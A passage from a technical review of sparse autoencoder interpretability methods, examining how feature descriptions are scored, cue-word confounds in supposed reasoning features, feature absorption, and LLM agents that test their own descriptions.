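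Suppose 1% of passages in a corpus are about web development and this feature is active on one in twenty of those. A detection test with 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones will average about 0.5 inactive passages on web development, so a scorer given the description "web development" will classify about 99.5% of the passages correctly. If the 50 inactive passages are all about web development in languages other than Dart, the same scorer will answer "active" every time and get 50% right, no better than chance. The description "Dart code" would do well on both tests, so only the second test distinguishes the two descriptions.

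The random negatives do not reveal that the broad description is wrong about 95% of the passages it covers. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, credits Ma and colleagues with formalising this as a *recall bias*, meaning that the usual scores reward a description for covering the activating texts and barely penalise it for covering others. Ma and colleagues report that their closer negatives exposed biases in existing methods. They also obtained better descriptions by dividing each one into components and refining it over several rounds. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used an agent that tests its own descriptions for a similar task.

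Similar sentences are not necessarily minimal pairs. A passage about JavaScript that doesn't activate a feature may differ from a passage about Dart that does in length, purpose and vocabulary as well as language. If the feature's description leads someone to predict that the JavaScript passage will activate it, the description is too broad, but the error doesn't show which property is missing. To find that property, the researcher could write the same short program in both languages and compare the activations.

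The negatives should also match the activating passages in format. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines scoring data in which the activating passages are 17 tokens long and always have their strongest activation at the ninth token. A rule that ignores the description scored 0.979 by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked. It still scored 0.880 when the marks in the negatives were placed at random. A high score on such data is therefore poor evidence that a description is right, though the paper did not show that this cue changes how features rank against each other.

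Some features need near misses that match on more than topic. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that SAE features that supposedly track reasoning can instead respond to simpler properties that accompany it.

### Testing a feature without a description

When a text fits the description but the feature is inactive, the description may be too broad, or the feature may have missed a text of the kind it normally responds to. For neurons, it is reasonable to blame the description, since a neuron is part of the model and has no separate purpose it could fail to serve. SAE features come from a separate training process that can go wrong, and many of them don't reappear when the training is repeated. In five models that Delisle and Tan studied, only 47 to 63% of features had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start.

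Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two explanations by testing features without their descriptions. They collect 15 short passages that activate a feature and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding a machine-written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

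The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The team sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the passages were cut to about 20 tokens. The results therefore exclude rare features and those that depend on a long context.

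Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. These estimates are rough because each is based on only ten texts. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would be active on five or fewer of ten independent texts about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have a higher sensitivity than estimated. The probability that it would be active on two or fewer is below 1 in 10,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 23.

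The generated texts might have been bad imitations. To check, the team showed annotators several activating passages and one further text without saying where it came from. The annotators judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 generated texts "unrelated". The generated texts do seem to resemble the examples, but the feature may depend on a detail that all the activating examples share and that neither the annotators nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed.

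A feature with a good description and poor sensitivity could mislead its users. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active only on harmful requests. Someone who reads its top examples may assume it detects harmful requests in general, when it responds to only some of them.

Larger SAEs did worse on this measure. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline also appeared in all seven types of SAE the team tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of large SAEs.

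### How a specific feature takes cases from a general one

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. *A is for Absorption* gives the example of a mathematics feature in a small SAE, which may split into features for algebra, geometry and so on in a larger one. If the general mathematics feature remains alongside the specific ones, it may stop responding to algebra.

The training loss explains why. Suppose that every text about mathematics adds a direction *u* to the model's vector, and that a text about algebra adds both *u* and a second direction *v*. Let *u* and *v* be perpendicular and have length 1. The SAE can represent an algebra text with two features, one for each direction, or with a single feature that combines them:

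$$u + v = 1 \cdot u + 1 \cdot v \qquad \text{(total activation 2)}$$

$$u + v = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{(total activation about 1.41)}$$

Both versions rebuild the vector exactly. The loss penalises total activation, so training favours the second. The general feature must then be inactive on algebra. The encoder can do this by computing *u*·*x* − *v*·*x*, which is 1 for a text that contains only *u* and 1 − 1 = 0 for an algebra text. The lower total activation is possible because algebra always comes with mathematics. If *v* often occurred without *u*, the SAE would still need a separate feature for it. *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, a post from an AI safety research training programme, gives a general argument of this kind for a simplified SAE.

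Absorption could explain why large SAEs have lower sensitivity, since they have more specific features that can activate in place of general ones. But Tian and colleagues didn't measure how many of the missing activations it caused. Absorption explained almost none of the missed Indonesian verbs described earlier, so a researcher should look for a specific feature that activated instead before concluding that absorption caused a miss.

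Searching for features that are active together is not enough to find that feature. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examines the common assumption that a specific feature is active only when its general one is, and shows that relying on it often links features with unrelated meanings. A search based on this assumption would also miss complete absorption, where the general feature is inactive whenever the specific one is active. Comparing the features' directions is more informative. In the example above, the combined feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with *u*, because it carries the general meaning as well as the specific one. A feature that carried only *v* would have a similarity of zero.

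### Which pair exposes which failure

An overly broad description, an overly narrow one and absorption need different pairs, because the description predicts a different result in each case.

| Failure | Pair | What the description predicts | What the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Web development" is too broad for a feature that tracks Dart | The same program in Dart and in JavaScript | active on both | active only on Dart |
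| "Small changes" is too narrow for a neuron that tracks changes of any size | "negligible impact" and "drastic impact" | active only on "negligible" | active on both |
| An algebra feature has absorbed cases from a mathematics feature | A geometry exercise and an algebra exercise | active on both | active only on geometry |

The Dart and algebra pairs give the same form of result, so one pair can't distinguish a broad description from absorption, and the researcher has to test more kinds of text. The Dart feature should be inactive on JavaScript, Python and every other programming language, in which case "Dart code" describes it well. The mathematics feature should be active on most branches of mathematics, and on algebra texts another feature with an overlapping direction should be active.

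A better description solves the first problem. With absorption, a more accurate description, "mathematics except algebra", would capture what the feature does but not why, so it may be more useful to describe the two features together as a group.

An unexpected activation also needs a follow-up. If a feature described as "small changes" responds to "drastic", the description is probably too narrow. If it also responds to Korean text, it probably has a second meaning, and a description broad enough to cover both would include a lot of text that doesn't activate the feature. Testing opposites and other close variants finds the first kind of error but will hardly ever find the second, which requires searching ordinary text, as Huang and colleagues did for their Type II errors.

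### One description for many features

Even a description that passes all these tests may fit several features. McCann counted how often features share a description in a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia 70M. Human experts had written the descriptions for an earlier project. The set had only 235 different descriptions, and 593 features (82.1%) shared theirs with at least one other. The most common description, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

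McCann also measured the remaining ambiguity in bits. If *n*<sub>a</sub> features share description *a*, and there are *N* features in all, the average uncertainty after reading a description is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

Picking out one feature from 722 takes log<sub>2</sub> 722, or about 9.5 bits. The descriptions supply 6.65 bits and leave 2.85, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The 101 features for plural nouns account for about 0.93 of the remaining bits, or a third.

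These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical SAE, because the set contains many features related to nouns and verb agreement and combines two models and many layers. The features for plural nouns come from 18 different places in the models, and nobody would expect a separate name for each. Ten features described as "she" are stronger evidence of a problem, because all ten come from a single place. Some of the shared descriptions were also too broad. The experts noted that certain "plural nouns" features are active in algebra or in scientific text, which the short description omits.

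Detection scores can't reveal the overlap, because they test one feature at a time. If two features are active on the same passages and have the same description, they get the same score. McCann proposes comparing each feature with the features most similar to it. The scorer sees the feature's description and two texts, one that activates only that feature and one that activates only a similar feature. It then rates how well the description fits each text. If the description is equally true of both features, the scorer will favour the right text about half the time. McCann has not yet tried this on machine-written descriptions.

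For "plural nouns", such a pair might be a sentence about polynomials and one about shoes. If each activates a different feature, the description needs to mention the subject matter. If two features are active on exactly the same texts, no such pair exists, and a researcher could tell them apart only by their effects on the model's output.

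## Supposed reasoning features tested with planted cue words

Reasoning is harder to recognise in a text than plural nouns or Dart code. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Several research groups have found SAE features that are much more active on these chains than on other text, and have interpreted these features as part of the model's reasoning. But chains of thought are full of phrases like "let's", "wait" and "first, I need to", and a feature for those phrases would show the same difference.

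George Ma, Zhongyuan Liang, Irene Chen and Somayeh Sojoudi of Berkeley tried to separate the two explanations in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026). They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it is active on reasoning about many subjects and much less active on other text. It must also not respond to text that contains typical reasoning phrases but no reasoning, and it must stay active when the same reasoning is reworded.

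### Comparing two collections of text

The Berkeley team chose candidates much as earlier studies had. They took chains of thought from two collections, one of 1,000 hard mathematics problems and one of about 6,000 questions on many subjects. For comparison they used the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books and papers. They sampled 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each collection, recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, and ranked the features by Cohen's *d*:

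$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of activations. The main experiments covered three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models from Google, and one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The team tested these seven model layers with two reasoning collections, for a total of 14 configurations, and kept the top 100 features in each. Their average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations, which is conventionally considered medium to large.

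A feature that detects a single word can score just as well. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on any passage with "let's" and zero on the rest. If "let's" occurs in 40% of the reasoning passages and 2% of the others, the average activations are 4 and 0.2, the pooled standard deviation is about 3.6, and *d* is about 1.05.

A minimal pair would rule this feature out, because either both texts would contain "let's" or neither would. The two collections differ in stock phrases, subject, format and how often the writer says "I", and any of these differences could account for a high *d*.

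The top-ranked features also depended heavily on the choice of reasoning collection. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for the mathematics problems were also in the top 100 for the general questions. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high for both.

### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the rest

The paper gives a simplified mathematical argument for why SAEs might favour cue words. Suppose the model's vector for a piece of reasoning has a fixed amount *a* of one direction, which represents a cue such as "wait". The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and is spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, all perpendicular. The amounts along these directions, *x*<sub>2</sub> to *x*<sub>k</sub>, are random with mean zero and variance *b*² / (*k* − 1), so the expected sum of their squares is *b*² for any number of directions.

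If a sparse code *z* minimises the usual SAE loss, here the sum of (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>i</sub>)² + λ|*z*<sub>i</sub>| over all the directions, the solution is

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

Every amount shrinks by λ/2, and anything smaller than that becomes zero. If *a* and *b* are both 1, λ is 0.4, and there are 100 other directions, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The other amounts are typically about 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, so the code keeps only about 1% of their squared length. With four other directions, it would keep about half. The team proves a similar result for TopK SAEs.

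The varied part disappears because it is spread thinly across its directions, even if the SAE has a feature for each one. This differs from absorption, where another feature takes over that part.

However, the argument works only if reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the formula would preserve it as it does the cue. Whether such a direction exists is the point in dispute, so the argument explains how an SAE could miss reasoning but isn't evidence that SAEs do. It also leaves out how an SAE learns its directions.

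### Planting a feature's top tokens

The team tested whether cue words alone could activate the candidate features. For each feature, they listed the tokens, and the sequences of two or three tokens, on which it was most active in the reasoning text. They then inserted a few of these into passages from the Pile. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the front, scattered them through the passage, or replaced random words with them. In other versions, they inserted short sequences, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them.

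For each feature, the team compared 500 planted passages with 500 unaltered ones and kept the result of whichever method had the largest effect. Adding up the 14 main configurations gives these totals, which count a feature twice if it was a candidate for both reasoning collections:

| Effect of planting | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (*d* of 0.8 or more) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
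| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

The share with at least a small effect ranged from 45 to 90% across configurations. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, gave 59 to 94%.

With 500 passages on each side, a *d* of 0.2 is unlikely to be chance, but the effect is small. If activations followed a bell curve, a passage with planted cue words would have a higher activation than a randomly chosen unaltered passage only about 56% of the time. The candidates with a medium or large effect, which also happen to be 56% of the total, are therefore better evidence that cue words activate these features.

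The result also depends on the model. The team repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and two older Gemma 2 models. In the Gemma 2 models, planting cue words had a large effect on only 1 to 8% of the candidate features and a negligible effect on 44 to 57%.

Comparing the altered text only with unaltered text doesn't separate the effect of the particular tokens from the effect of where they were planted. The team reports which placement worked best for only one configuration, in which putting the tokens at the front worked best for 70% of features. Delisle and Tan found that some SAE features behave unusually at the start of a text, so position may have contributed. Planting three unrelated tokens in the same place would show how much of the effect is due to the particular tokens.

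### Searching for counterexamples

A feature that barely responds to planted cue words might instead respond to reasoning, a longer phrase or a style of writing. The team took up to 20 such features from each configuration, 248 in total, and had Gemini 3 Pro try to refute the idea that they track reasoning.

Gemini received the feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages with the activation at each token, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased five of the feature's top reasoning passages to remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation was more than half the highest value on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if its activation was below 5% of that value. Gemini could revise the proposed pattern and try again for up to ten rounds, and stopped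 once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

In the January version, Gemini wrote new reasoning texts instead of paraphrases. Paraphrasing is closer to a minimal pair because the problem and its solution stay the same.

None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. The same search on 117 features from the three additional models also found no genuine reasoning features.

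One feature in the smaller Gemma 3 model was strongly active on "First, I need to consider the number of marbles Olivia initially possesses". It was just as active on "First, I need to wipe the table", but inactive on a paraphrase that began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally". Planting cue words had a negligible effect on this feature, even though a short phrase activates it, so a negligible effect doesn't show that a feature follows the meaning of a text.

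Gemini described the feature as a detector of the phrase "First, I need to", active on the word "I". That can't be quite right, because "need to" comes after "I" and so can't affect the activation there. The counterexamples rule out reasoning, but they differ from the original in many words, so they don't show what the feature tracks. Comparing "First, I need to wipe the table" with "Later, I need to wipe the table" would test whether the feature depends on "First".

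A strict test of this kind could also reject a good feature that occasionally misses. If a feature responds to 90% of reasoning texts and the paraphrases are independent, it would miss at least three of 50 paraphrases about 89% of the time, but at least three of the first ten only 7% of the time. In the team's tally of 153 features, three quarters of the searches finished within two rounds, or at most ten paraphrases, so occasional misses can't explain most of those failures.

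### What counts as reasoning

The results depend on Gemini's judgment of which texts contain reasoning, and some of its examples are debatable. The paper counts "deliberative planning" as reasoning, but one supposedly non-reasoning text begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and the writer then plans to look up the recommended pressure. A planning feature ought to be active on this text.

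Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. In one original passage, a writer plans how to answer a question about the ethics of AI. The paraphrase drops the plan and keeps only the claim that the risks are greatest when developers collect data, so a planning feature should be inactive on the paraphrase.

Other examples are much clearer. A feature that is active on "First, I need to catch my breath" responds to something other than reasoning. Another feature was inactive on a paraphrase that subtracts 27 from 100 and explains why borrowing is necessary, which is reasoning by any ordinary definition.

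These examples come from one configuration, and the same model proposed the pattern, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict. Human judges who didn't know the activations could sort the texts more reliably. Running the search on a feature whose meaning is well established would also help check that a good feature can pass.

The search covered only 248 of the 364 features on which planting cue words had a negligible effect, and none of the 255 on which it had a small effect. Those 255 could still respond more strongly to reasoning than to cue words, so the case against them is weaker.

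### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, argue that some SAE features do take part in reasoning. They studied the same DeepSeek-trained Llama model. To choose features, they first picked ten words that they associate with uncertainty, exploration or reflection, and that were more common in chains of thought from the model's teacher than in ordinary written solutions to the same problems. They scored each feature by how much of its activation fell near those words, with a bonus for responding to many of the ten. They then read examples for the top 200 features and kept 46.

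This comparison is closer than one with the Pile because both sides solve the same problems. But scoring features by cue words will also select features that track only cue words, so the argument depends on two further experiments.

One was *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's vectors while it writes. Galichin and colleagues first tried all 46 features on 500 mathematics problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 changed it little, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then tested the nine that improved accuracy, and one that shortened the chains, on two other benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where one feature raised accuracy from 53.3 to 66.7%, or from 16 problems to 20. The problem set is small, and this was the best result among the ten features.

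The Berkeley team has another explanation for such gains. Strengthening a feature for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model then does what it normally does after that word, such as checking its work. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had improved accuracy on competition problems by inserting "wait" where a model was about to stop thinking. Longer thinking can't explain the largest gain, though, because the average chain of thought became shorter, going from 12,400 to 12,000 tokens.

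The Berkeley team also tried steering with three features in the larger Gemma 3 model. Accuracy on AIME fell from 26.7% to 20% and 10% with two of them and didn't change with the third. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* calls the changes minimal in its abstract, which doesn't fit these figures. Two of the GPQA results are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so steering probably disrupted the model's answers, which would tell us little about what the features represent.

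Galichin and colleagues' other experiment is harder to explain by cue words alone. They compared SAEs trained on Llama before and after its reasoning training, and counted a feature as present if an SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's. None of the 46 features was present in the original model. When they trained the original model's SAE further on chains of thought, only 4% appeared, although the text contained all the cue words. When they used both the reasoning model and the chains of thought, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on the order of training.

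A simple detector of "wait" should have appeared in the original model too. The reasoning training evidently changed how the model represents these passages. But the change might be about what to write after "wait", or the training might have rotated an existing direction enough that it fell below the threshold, as the paper acknowledges.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Berkeley team used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues but chose its own candidate features. Planting cue words had at least a small effect on 77% of these candidates for the mathematics problems and 59% for the general questions, and the search rejected all 40 candidates it covered. The team didn't test the 46 features as a group, which would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

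### Reasoning spread over many features

The Berkeley team says its results don't rule out that many features together track reasoning, even if no single feature does. The results also don't rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning. A crossed design, which tests all four combinations of cue and reasoning being present or absent, could measure each part.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of contrast for *backtracking*, where a writer abandons one plan for another. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without the cue word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but isn't backtracking. They trained SAEs on the average vector of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. With the cue words removed, one of these SAEs detected 66% of the backtracking,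 while two ordinary SAEs detected less than 5%. The ordinary SAEs' result agrees with the Berkeley results. The 66% suggests that the information is in the model but that SAEs trained on single tokens largely miss it. However, the detection rate doesn't count false alarms, which a detector must also keep low.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, trained probes on the model's whole vectors, instead of using SAEs, to distinguish eight steps of mathematical problem-solving, such as recalling a formula or splitting a problem into parts. In Qwen3-8B, the probes ranked a passage with the right step above one with another step 94% of the time on average, compared with 85% for a classifier given only the words. The probes still scored 92% on passages containing vocabulary typical of a different step.

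The probes therefore use more than individual cue words. But the word-based classifiers ignored most word order, so some of the nine-point advantage could come from phrases like "First, I need to". A classifier that reads whole sentences would be a fairer comparison.

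## Agents that write their own test sentences

The Berkeley team used Gemini to refute a single idea, that a feature tracks reasoning. Other researchers have built agents to describe a feature, starting from its top-activating examples. An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop, chooses its next step and can use tools, such as a function that returns a feature's activation on any text. It proposes a description, writes sentences to test it, and revises it after seeing the activations, much like the loop Erlewine teaches for elicitation. Some teams report large gains over descriptions written in one pass, and others report none.

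### SAGE and the "can't" feature

Han and colleagues built SAGE from several copies of GPT-5 with different instructions. It works on one feature at a time:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten passages with the strongest activations and proposes four hypotheses.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a test text that should strongly activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
3. A program runs the text through the model and returns the activation.
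4. GPT-5 compares the activation with the prediction and decides what to do with the hypothesis.
5. When it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or reached a limit on the number of rounds, it looks for gaps in the evidence and writes a final description from the accepted ones.

In step 4, SAGE makes one of four decisions. It can *accept* a hypothesis after a strong activation or *reject* it after repeated failures. If the prediction was partly right, it can *refine* the hypothesis and test the new version. The fourth decision, *refute*, is misleadingly named, because SAGE keeps the hypothesis for the moment and writes a different test text to find out why the first one failed.

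Neuronpedia's description of one Qwen3-4B feature was about English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the feature's activation was zero on both. The feature was active on "can't", so SAGE described it as a detector of the ending "'t" after "can". Passages with "can't" fit both descriptions, so telling them apart takes near misses such as "won't" and "don't". These words have the same ending as "can't", so the zero activations also show that the ending alone isn't enough to activate the feature.

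Comparing the feature's activation on "I can't stay" and "I cannot stay" would show whether the spelling matters or only the meaning. Absorption could also explain the two zeros, if more specific features respond to "won't" and "don't". If so, the feature should still be active on some other contractions, such as "isn't" and "couldn't".

Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, was described as being about multithreading, in which a program uses "locks" to stop two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE found that the feature was active on such code in Python, C++ and Java but not on "He turned the lock on the door." This sentence is a near miss, but it doesn't form a minimal pair with the code because they differ in format as well as subject. A sentence such as "The second process waited for the lock" would help separate the effects of format and subject, since it is about software but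 isn't code.

SAGE also picks its tests differently from a field linguist, who looks for a sentence for which two surviving hypotheses predict different results. SAGE writes each text for one hypothesis, and the text may fit the others too. If SAGE had tested the "n't" hypothesis only with "I can't stay", it would have accepted the hypothesis.

### What SAGE's accuracy figures measure

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in each of three models. They used two measures to compare its descriptions with one-pass descriptions that GPT-5 wrote from the same examples using Neuronpedia's method.

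- **Generative accuracy.** A language model writes new sentences from the description alone. A sentence counts as a success if its highest activation is more than half the highest value in the original ten examples.
- **Predictive accuracy.** This is a simulation score on unseen passages.

| Model | Layer | Generative, one-pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
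| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
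| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the twelve rows, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Predictive accuracy was tied in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B. Each row covers only ten features, so a difference of 0.02 means little.

The larger gain is in generative accuracy, which has the more serious flaw. It uses only texts that fit the description, so it doesn't penalize a description for being too narrow. For example, if a feature responds to every "n't" contraction and an agent describes it as "the word *can't*", every sentence written from that description will contain "can't" and activate the feature, giving a perfect score. If the feature instead responds only to "can't", the description is "n't contractions", and one in five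 generated sentences contains "can't", the score is 0.2. An agent that keeps narrowing its descriptions will therefore do well on this measure whether or not the narrowing is justified.

Some of SAGE's descriptions are very narrow. One lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" as words that activate a feature, and "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster" as words that don't. This description mostly records the words SAGE tried. Sentences written from it would probably activate the feature, but it helps little in predicting how the feature will respond to a new word.

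A description that is too narrow scores lower on predictive accuracy when the unseen passages include activations it doesn't cover. The rise in predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71 is therefore better evidence that SAGE's descriptions are more accurate than the one-pass ones.

### One first draft against four revisions

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system called InterpAgent. One part searches for features that separate groups of texts, such as Spanish texts and texts in other languages. The other part explains a feature by testing hypotheses about what it means. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't, then records the activations. Because it uses matched texts, InterpAgent is closer to the minimal-pair method than SAGE, which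 uses single test texts.

InterpAgent scores each hypothesis in seven ways. Three rely on a language model's answers about the texts, as detection and fuzzing do. The others are a language model's overall rating of the hypothesis, a comparison of its wording with the texts, and two statistics on the difference in activation (a significance test and Cohen's *d*). The system ranks the hypotheses on each score and averages the ranks. It then revises the hypothesis based on its weakest scores.

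In one case, the first draft said the feature responded to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions said that the text had to be in informal French, which the first draft had missed. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" both ranked well, so the system reported both meanings. None of that feature's revisions ranked as high as the original description.

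Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the one-pass first draft with up to four successive revisions. A revision ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With four revisions and one first draft, a revision would rank first for 80% of features if all five descriptions were equally good, which weakens their interpretation of the results as a consistent improvement.

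| Model writing the descriptions | Layer | Features | First draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
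| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With Claude, the first draft ranked first for 10 of the 60 features. If all five descriptions were equally good, the expected number would be 12, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini's first drafts also ranked first close to 20% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the first draft ranked first nearly twice as often as expected by chance, which suggests that a typical revision made the description worse. If the loop stopped early for some features, those features had fewer than four revisions, and the expected share for the first draft would be somewhat above 20%.

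The scores also have problems. In its version of fuzzing, InterpAgent marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and asks a language model whether they are responsible for the activation. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Randomly chosen tokens usually aren't responsible, so a vague description that seems to fit any token could get the best score. A fairer test would use new texts and compare each first draft with only the final revision, which would win half the time by chance.

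### An agent that matched one pass

Parkhamchuk and Payne started from the failures of one-pass descriptions. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, they report checking the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They wrote their own description of each feature and compared it with one from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the one-pass method. Nineteen of the 50 Delphi descriptions were faulty:

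- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was better described by its effect on the output.
- Two were wrong. For example, one said "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word description that could have been 14 words.

They then gave an agent tools to deal with these faults. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, change a feature's activation while the model was writing, and test a hypothesis in four ways. These included writing matched pairs in which only the relevant property changes, texts designed to disprove the hypothesis, and texts that it expected not to activate the feature. In one case, the agent used sentences about music videos to check whether "video" alone was enough to activate a feature, and the results showed that the feature was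 about recorded evidence instead.

The agent corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responded to nouns related to television. Overall, the agent did slightly worse than Delphi on the 27 features that Parkhamchuk and Payne scored for every method. They also had interpretability experts write descriptions, using Neuronpedia and their own tests. The third score in the table, embedding, compares numerical representations of the description and the passages.

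| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass (Delphi) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The experts averaged 67.6% across all three scores, compared with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. That gap of 14 to 16 points is large, but smaller than the 24 to 26 points in the post's summary, which compares the other two averages with the experts' detection score alone (58%).

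### Why careful descriptions lose points

One of the 27 features is active on "so far". Delphi described it as the phrase "so far" and got a detection score of 97.5%. The human description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature. This description scored 59%.

Every passage that fits the short description also fits the long human description, so the long one didn't lose points by covering too little. If half the test passages activate the feature, a score of 97.5% means that the short description led to errors on at most 5% of the activating passages, perhaps those with "thus far" or "to date". Covering them could have added at most 2.5 points. The long description instead lost 38.5 points because the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, applied it badly.

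This could have happened in at least two ways. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications confused the scorer. If it became too strict and rejected every inactive passage, a score of 59% would mean it recognised only 18% of the activating ones. Or it may have become too lenient, since the description mentions "to", which occurs in many English passages. A scorer that accepted all the activating passages and 82% of the inactive ones would also score 59%.

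The human description, that the feature is active on "so" when it is part of "so far", probably isn't quite right either. Gemma 2 processes text from left to right, so the activation on "so" can't depend on whether "far" comes next. The feature may instead be active on "so" in contexts where "far" is likely to follow, such as "the best film I have seen so". Neither description mentions this, and detection wouldn't reveal it unless the test included passages where "so" appears in such a context but is followed by another word.

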